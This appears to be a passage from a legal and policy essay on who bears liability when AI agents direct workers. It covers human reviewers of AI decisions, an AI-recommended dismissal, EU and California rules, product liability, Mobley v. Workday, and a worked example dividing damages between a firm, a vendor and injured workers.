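Some companies now give AI agents names and job titles and list them on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Of these managers, 23 percent said their company already listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow, and 31 percent said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

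The researchers then gave managers 20 minutes to check five documents containing deliberate errors, either job descriptions or budget reports. Everyone in the same field saw the same documents. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, another that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that the author was Alex, a human employee. The final analysis covered 813 people.

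Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. But among managers whose companies already had AI agents on their org chart, calling the agent an employee lowered accuracy, a score that combines the share of errors they caught with the share of their corrections that were right. These managers scored 0.44 out of 1 when they thought a tool had written the documents and about 0.37 when they thought ALEX-3 had, a fall of 16 percent. Their accuracy was low even with the tool label.

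The label also changed whom these managers held responsible. Managers in the tool group, asked to divide 100 points of accountability, gave themselves 51 and the AI system 19. The AI employee label lowered the manager's share by about 9 points and raised the system's by about 8. One manager told the researchers that when the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." In Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, another manager describes colleagues asking why "Kevin", their AI agent, had made a mistake.

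The same managers asked for a further review in about 72 percent of cases instead of 50. The researchers paid them for asking when they had caught fewer than half the errors and charged them for asking needlessly. Asking for help after a weak review is sensible, but Wiles told Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that these managers were "kicking it down the road" because they already felt that it wasn't their job. Two supervisors who each independently caught 39 percent of errors would together catch 63 percent, but they would catch far fewer if each relied on the other to look.

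I would treat the result as a warning, not an established effect. If managers from these companies took part at the same rate as everyone else, there were about 190 of them, or some 60 for each label. The researchers also could not assign managers to companies at random. They found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern, but other differences could.

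If the effect is real, calling the storage firm's agent a "shift manager" harms the firm in two ways. The title gives Ana better grounds to believe the agent can promise her double pay, and it may make the human supervisor read the agent's promises less carefully.

### The dismissal at Andon Market as a review

The August dismissal had the kind of approval that many policies require, but the people at Andon Labs who approved Luna's recommendation had also shaped it with their prompts.

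This can be seen as a safeguard that worked. Luna's first recommendation, a warning, rested on an incomplete record because Luna had no information about in-person conversations, and someone who knew more corrected it. The company was also open about its part, writing that Luna "needed a nudge from us", according to Pirate Wires, and it kept the decision with the legal employer. In *AI-Informed Dismissal*, Corbeels (2026) calls the process "human-steered" and thinks the important question is who remains accountable once a recommendation turns into action.

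The less flattering interpretation is that people at the company had largely made up their minds and the software made their view look neutral. When Luna first proposed a lenient response, they gave it more evidence against the employee, then accepted its harsher second proposal. An employee who hears that an AI reviewed the whole record and recommended dismissal might reasonably take that as an independent opinion, without knowing what the managers had typed.

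The second interpretation fits the order of events better, even if the outcome was fair. A reviewer who questions only lenient recommendations is steering the agent rather than checking it. To find out which is happening, a company could ask the agent for the best case for keeping the employee, hear the employee's side, and give the decision to someone who hadn't written the prompts. The Amsterdam appeal court looked for something similar when it dismissed Uber's human reviews as symbolic, partly because nobody had spoken to the drivers. Companies should also save the prompts with the recommendation, which on its own would make Luna look much more decisive than it was.

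### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts focused more on the operators and pilots than on the systems that had confused them.

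In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a phone. Investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but had not correctly predicted her path. They also found that Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system drove, and had cut the crew from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. An attentive operator might well have saved Herzberg, so Vasquez deserved some of the blame. But Uber had given one person a monotonous job that people are known to do badly.

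The Tempe case also shows that blame and payment can fall on different people. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within weeks. A similar split is likely in a warehouse, where the firm or its insurer usually pays the damages while a supervisor gets the warning letter. The crumple zone therefore mainly exposes supervisors to discipline, damage to their reputation and criminal charges.

Line supervisors are the obvious candidates to become moral crumple zones, people blamed for errors they had little power to prevent. The storage firm's log would show the supervisor's name and when they approved Ana's order, but not who chose the deadline and the approval screen. Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. That would help with the managers who blame Kevin, but an owner who lacks the time or authority to control the agent would be in the same position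 as the supervisor.

Workers can also take the blame, and they have even less control than reviewers. In the Hong Kong typhoon case, the rider still bore 20 percent of the fault. Workers sometimes deserve a share of the blame, but courts should ask whether they could realistically have refused, as they should with reviewers.

### Oversight duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, treats many AI systems used in employment as "high-risk," including those that recruit people, affect promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate workers, or allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Ana's agent might fall outside the rule on tasks if it chose her only because she was free, but not if it also tracks how well people perform.

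Whoever builds a high-risk system, usually the vendor, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months where it controls them, and inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

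These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, a European warehouse can put an agent in charge of its staff without fulfilling these duties, although the GDPR and safety law already apply.

The Act covers information, competence and authority fairly well. "Support" might include enough time, but the Act does not limit how many decisions one person may review or specifically protect a reviewer who says no. The Platform Work Directive protects the people who oversee a platform's automated systems from dismissal, discipline and other ill-treatment for doing that job, and it requires platforms to have enough of them. But it does not cover employers like the storage firm.

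California came close to adopting a general rule in 2025, when its legislature passed SB 7, which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act." The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied primarily on the system's output, a human reviewer would have had to examine that output and gather other relevant information. In theory, a manager who only clicked "approve" would have violated this rule.

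Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025, the day AB 316 became law. He objected that its notice requirements were unfocused and would reach businesses using harmless tools, and he pointed to the privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a new version, SB 947, in 2026. Whether or not the new bill passes, the privacy regulator's rules give larger employers a reason to keep a real human decision-maker from January 2027.

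### Does a reviewer change who is liable?

Adding a reviewer seldom lets the deployer escape liability, and it can make the deployer easier to sue. Ben's case was weakest when every human had been careful and only the agent had erred. If a supervisor glanced at the order for Ana to work alone and approved it, the supervisor may have been careless. Ben could then rely on respondeat superior, which makes a firm liable for its employees' carelessness, rather than on a new legal theory about software.

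If the supervisor had 300 orders to approve and could not see the pallet's weight, he may not have been careless. Ben would then argue that the firm was careless to rely on a check that could not work. The experiments on reviewers make this easier to prove, since a firm that reads them would know that people miss many plausible errors and feel confident when they do.

In a negligence claim, the firm has good evidence of reasonable care if a trained supervisor had time to check the decision, saw the relevant facts and made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly. This evidence helps less against Ana if she is an employee in England, because the mine owner in *Wilsons* was still liable despite appointing a qualified manager.

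Data protection law is the main area in which a human reviewer's involvement can exempt a decision from a set of rules, which is why Uber relied on its reviewers in the Amsterdam litigation.

In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), an American discrimination case, a hospital's vice-president of human resources dismissed a technician after reviewing his file. The technician said his supervisors had complained about him out of hostility to his service as an army reservist. The Supreme Court held that the vice-president's own review did not automatically protect the hospital if a biased supervisor's report had contributed to the dismissal. This rule does not transfer directly to AI agents, which have no hostile motive. But people who challenge AI recommendations can often rely on disparate impact, a theory based on a practice's effects instead of anyone's motive. *From Hire to Fire*, in the University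 of Miami Business Law Review, notes that a court let age-discrimination claims against Workday, the screening-software vendor, proceed on this theory as a nationwide collective action.

The reviewer is also personally liable for his own negligence, but claimants seldom sue someone on a supervisor's wage when they can sue the employer. The position changes if the firm hires an outside company to monitor its agent, because that company is easy to name and likely to be insured. AB 316 still lets a California defendant argue that another person or entity was at fault. Ben could then sue the monitoring company too, while the storage firm would still be liable for its own carelessness in setting the deadline and configuring the agent.

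## How is the loss divided between the deployer, its suppliers, the platform and the worker?

An injured person usually sues whoever is easiest to find and most likely to pay, which in Ana's case is the storage firm. The firm may not bear the whole loss, because after paying it can try to recover money from the vendor, the developer, the platform or even Ana. How much it gets back depends partly on contracts that Ana and Ben have never seen. The victims also need to know who else is liable in case the firm cannot pay.

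### Contribution between wrongdoers

When several parties are liable for the same injury, English law lets the victim collect the full sum from any one of them, a rule called joint and several liability. Whoever paid can then claim contribution, a share of the money, from the others. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, courts set each share at what is just and equitable given that party's responsibility. A share can be as much as 100 percent, so a firm that took every precaution but still broke its non-delegable duty to Ana might recover the full sum from a careless vendor.

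According to Mills & Reeve, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July statement concludes that whoever pays under a non-delegable duty may seek contribution from the party actually at fault, such as an AI developer. But the Act allows contribution only from someone who was also liable to the victim. If the developer owed Ana no duty of care, the firm cannot claim a share from it, however much the model's behaviour contributed to the order.

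According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks companies that train general-purpose models are unlikely to owe a duty for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because people can use such a model in so many ways. A developer may know that businesses use its model to manage staff but know nothing about pallets. The taskforce also expects developers to be liable only rarely for other people's misuse, and compares them to knife makers, who know that some buyers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far wider damage.

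A vendor with a narrower product is more exposed. In the taskforce's example, the maker of a tool that helps radiologists read scans may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, hard for a radiologist to detect and harmful. A vendor that sells an agent for running loading bays is in much the same position, since it knows that the agent will give lifting orders and that workers may not notice errors in them. Issuing updates to fix known risks may also suggest that the vendor has taken on a duty. That seems to punish careful vendors, but A&O Shearman thinks the risk of being sued for leaving a fault unrepaired probably outweighs the incentive to do nothing.

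According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. This is compatible with the passage on general models if the developer also sells the finished agent, because a company that trains a model, builds a warehouse manager on it and advertises the result would struggle to argue that it did not foresee the model's use in warehouses.

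American rules vary by state, and many states have cut back joint liability. In California, each defendant can owe all of the victim's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering. An employee whom workers' compensation law bars from suing her employer can still sue a supplier, and the supplier generally cannot claim contribution from the employer unless the employer agreed to that in writing before the accident. A vendor could therefore end up as the main defendant in Ana's case even though the firm made most of the mistakes.

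### Indemnity clauses and insurance

Businesses rarely leave this division to a judge, and the taskforce expects contracts to settle most losses within the AI supply chain. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover another's losses from a given kind of claim. A vendor might promise to reimburse the storage firm if the vendor's agent injures someone, and the firm might promise to reimburse the vendor for any claim that results from the firm's instructions.

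In *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), the Court of Appeal enforced such a clause against a customer after a fatal accident. A company had hired out an excavator with its driver, on terms that made the customer responsible for the driver's mistakes. The driver carelessly killed a man, whose widow recovered damages from the company that owned the machine. English law does not let a business exclude liability for negligently causing death or injury, but the widow had already been paid, and the clause only determined which company would bear the cost. Renting an agent from a vendor is similar to hiring an excavator with its driver, so a clause like this might also make the deployer bear the cost of the agent's mistakes.

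Many software contracts also cap what the supplier owes, often at a year's fees. A&O Shearman describes vendors as the "squeezed middle" because they may owe customers more than they can recover from the developer. A small storage firm that accepts a vendor's standard terms may likewise be unable to recover its full loss from the vendor. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in standard terms, but they are reluctant to release businesses from bad bargains.

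Insurance determines who pays in most injury cases. An insurer that compensates a victim normally takes over its customer's right to claim from others, so a later dispute between the firm and the vendor is often between their insurers. Cover for AI became less certain in January 2026, when Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest of them removes cover for bodily injury, and a deployer whose policy contains it may have to pay Ben itself.

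### When the agent is a defective product

Contribution and most indemnities depend on somebody's fault or promise, but under product liability a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product even if it was careful and promised nothing. It is unclear whether software counts as a product.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products, generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical object, such as a self-driving car. Pure software and online services are probably outside it, though the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, announced in July 2025 that it would review the point. American courts disagree on whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the design of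 its app.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it. An agent already on sale before then stays under the 1985 rules. However, an update or continued learning that substantially modifies the agent counts as placing a new product on the market, so it could bring an older agent under the new rules.

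A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at how the manufacturer presents the product, how people will foreseeably use and misuse it, what other products it will work with, and whether it can keep learning. A warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. In negligence, however, the best defence is often that the behaviour was unexpected.

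Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the firm could not claim for its smashed pallet. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim uses it only for work, and damage to data that the victim does not use for work. Lost income and medical bills that result from an injury count, as do pain and suffering where national law allows compensation for them. Pure financial loss does not count, so Ana could claim for her injury but not for her double pay. The directive also excludes discrimination and privacy breaches.

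The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive eases this in several ways:

- Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that is easy to understand. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
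- If the product was defective and the injury is of a kind the defect typically causes, the court presumes the causal link.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works.

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

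A vendor would have two serious arguments against Ana. The first is that the agent's message was only information, which is not a product under the directive. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmful advice about a horseradish treatment in a newspaper's health column did not make the newspaper defective. But the newspaper only printed the advice, whereas the agent's function was to decide who moved what and to give the order, and the directive's preamble recognises that software can cause damage through its execution. The second argument, that the agent was safe and the firm failed to enter its lifting rule, is stronger, though the public can probably expect an agent sold for loading bays to come with some limit on lone lifting.

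If the agent is defective, the vendor owes Ana and Ben the full amount even if the storage firm's careless deadline also contributed. The developer may be liable as the maker of a component if the model was defective, but not if it can prove that the fault lay in the vendor's design. The storage firm normally counts as a manufacturer only if it built the agent for its own use or substantially modified it. An ordinary instruction like "every pallet by six" is unlikely to count as a substantial modification, since the vendor designed the agent to receive such instructions.

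The manufacturer cannot limit its liability to victims by contract, but the companies can divide the cost among themselves. The directive allows a larger manufacturer to agree not to recover compensation from a small software firm whose component it uses.

### Suing the vendor as the employer's agent

Product liability does not help a job applicant whom software rejects because of age or race. In the United States, the main attempt to hold a vendor liable for such discrimination is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in February 2023. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

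Federal discrimination law applies to employers, which it defines to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Lin allowed Mobley's claims about the effects of Workday's software to proceed on that basis (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, 2024). She reasoned that employers cannot escape liability by handing hiring to somebody else, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that they had handed part of it to Workday. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. She also distinguished Workday from a company whose spreadsheet an employer uses to filter out older workers by birth date, because that company supplies a tool and makes no hiring decision.

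Chang (2026) defends the ruling in *Algorithm as Agent*, arguing that courts should give "agent" its ordinary common-law meaning because the statute does not define the word. On this reading, the ruling does not depend on guidance that the federal discrimination agency withdrew in January 2025. For Chang, whether a company is an agent depends on who has the power to decide. If recruiters almost never depart from the software's recommendations, the vendor is an agent even though a human formally makes the choice. A company that only publishes a model for anyone to download is not an agent.

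The main objection is that an agent acts under its principal's control, but Workday's customers cannot inspect its algorithm or direct how it scores each applicant. Chang answers that the right to control is enough, and that employers keep it because they can switch off features, audit results, override rejections or end the contract. Clients likewise control their lawyers without directing every argument. This answer is reasonable, but weaker for a small employer that cannot negotiate anything or audit the software.

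Workday also relies on an older appeal court decision, *Miller v. Maxwell's*, which protects individual supervisors from personal liability. Judge Lin thought its purpose was to spare people with limited resources, which has little to do with a large software company. Recruiters and staffing agencies have faced this kind of liability for decades, though vendors may warn that it would cripple their industry. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its more than 10,000 customers. Chang also finds support in California's 2025 regulations, which define an agent to include anyone who exercises an employer's traditional functions through an automated system. The regulators finished them after the July 2024 ruling, so they are not entirely independent confirmation of it.

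In May 2025 the court provisionally approved a nationwide collective action on the age claims, covering about 1.1 billion applications. On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday would be liable for its own conduct under that law whether or not the employers are liable. In early July she refused to let Workday appeal before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

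Workday still has a substantial defence. It argues that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under federal age law, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeal courts have accepted this argument. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates. Workday has called the lawsuit "without merit," according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*, and in June it won the right to withhold its bias-testing data as legally privileged.

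The ruling would help Ana if the vendor's agent stopped offering her shifts because of her age or a disability. It would help much less with a claim for her injury, because negligence law has no clause that extends an employer's duties to "any agent." For that claim, she would have to show that the vendor was careless or, in the EU, that its product was defective.

### Platform terms and missing deployers

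Platforms' terms commonly describe the company as a venue for introducing two sides and disclaim responsibility for the work. Such terms can bind Ana and the deployer, who agreed to them, but they do not bind Ben. In England, they cannot exclude the platform's liability for injuries caused by its own negligence. California courts refuse to enforce a release for gross negligence but often accept one for ordinary negligence. Courts can also look past the company's description of itself to what it does, as they have several times with Uber.

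A platform that only introduces people can argue that it did nothing wrong, which is a stronger defence than relying on its terms. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also generally protects websites from liability for what users post, which could include a dangerous job posted by a user's AI agent. The platform's position would be weaker if it chose the worker, set how the work was done, or kept a deployer's account open after learning that earlier workers had been harmed.

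Ana may still need the platform if she cannot find the deployer, or if the deployer is abroad with no local assets and a judgment in her favour would be hard to enforce. The EU directive deals with this problem for foreign manufacturers by making the importer and the manufacturer's EU representative liable. A distributor can also become liable if it fails to identify a responsible company within a month. No similar rule exists for foreign deployers.

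An insolvent deployer may still have insurance. British law lets an injured person claim directly from an insolvent company's insurer. California has a public fund that pays injured employees whose employers had no workers' compensation cover, but it does not help independent contractors. If several parties are jointly liable, the solvent ones pay the insolvent party's share. This helps victims but can be hard on a vendor that was only slightly at fault.

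### The worker's own liability

Ben can sue Ana personally if she moved the pallet carelessly, though he is more likely to sue the firm. After paying him, the firm may try to recover the money from her. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father and then recovered the money from the son. Insurers were uneasy about the result and agreed not to pursue employees in this way except for collusion or wilful misconduct. California goes further. Its Labor Code makes employers reimburse employees for losses that result from obeying the employer's directions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that the direction was unlawful. Ana would be well protected there if she had never heard of the two-person rule.

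Contractors lack these protections and often have no liability insurance. Some platforms' terms also require workers to reimburse the platform for claims connected with a job. A person hired by an AI agent for one afternoon could therefore bear more financial risk than a permanent employee doing the same work.

Criminal law gives more protection to a worker who doesn't know what she is involved in. Krook explains that someone who is used to commit a crime without knowing it is usually an innocent agent. A courier who delivers a sealed parcel without knowing or suspecting that it contains stolen goods lacks the guilty mind that theft or handling requires, and the law treats the person who arranged the delivery as the offender. The protection is weaker if she suspected the truth and chose not to ask, and some offences do not require guilty knowledge at all. She may still owe money in civil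 law, where even someone who honestly sells another person's property may have to pay the owner its value.

### Dividing $500,000

Suppose Ana's losses are $300,000 and Ben's are $200,000. A court finds the firm 60 percent at fault, the vendor 30 percent and Ana 10 percent because she knew the two-person rule. It does not find the developer or the platform at fault. Assume English-style rules, under which Ana can sue the firm and each wrongdoer owes the victims the full amount. Assume also that the firm is vicariously liable for Ana's carelessness towards Ben.

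Ana's own fault reduces her damages by 10 percent, to $270,000. Ben did nothing wrong and gets $200,000. The firm or its insurer pays both, for a total of $470,000.

The firm then claims from the vendor. For Ana's injury, the firm and the vendor are at fault 60 to 30, so the vendor owes a third of $270,000, or $90,000. For Ben's injury, the vendor owes 30 percent of $200,000, or $60,000. In total, the vendor pays $150,000 and the firm pays $320,000, including $20,000 for Ana's share of the harm to Ben. Ana bears the remaining $30,000 of her own loss.

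A contract can change this without affecting what the victims receive. The table shows where the $500,000 falls in different situations.

| Situation | Firm | Vendor | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm recovers from the vendor according to fault | $320,000 | $150,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Their contract caps the vendor's liability to the firm at $50,000 | $420,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
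| The firm has agreed to indemnify the vendor | $470,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |
| The firm has disappeared, and the vendor was careless | $0 | $470,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| The firm has disappeared, and the vendor was careful | $0 | $0 | $300,000 | $200,000 |

A firm with its own loading bay is easy to find, but a deployer who hires Ana through an anonymous account to clear a rented storage unit might well vanish. The vendor would then pay $470,000, although it bears only 30 percent of the fault, and its claim against the deployer for the amount above its share would be worthless. If California's rules applied, Ana were a contractor and half of each victim's loss were pain and suffering, the vendor would owe only $180,000 to Ana and $130,000 to Ben. The two victims would bear the remaining $190,000 of their losses.

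In the last row, the vendor was careful and the only other wrongdoer is Ana. In theory she owes Ben the full $200,000, although she was only 10 percent at fault, was injured herself and has received no compensation. She almost certainly can't pay, so the table shows Ben bearing the loss.

The EU directive would make the biggest difference. If the agent was defective and came onto the market after 9 December 2026, the vendor would owe damages even if it had been careful: $200,000 to Ben and up to $300,000 to Ana, less any reduction for her own fault. If the vendor was outside the EU, the victims could claim from the agent's importer. The platform would still owe nothing unless it had done something wrong itself.
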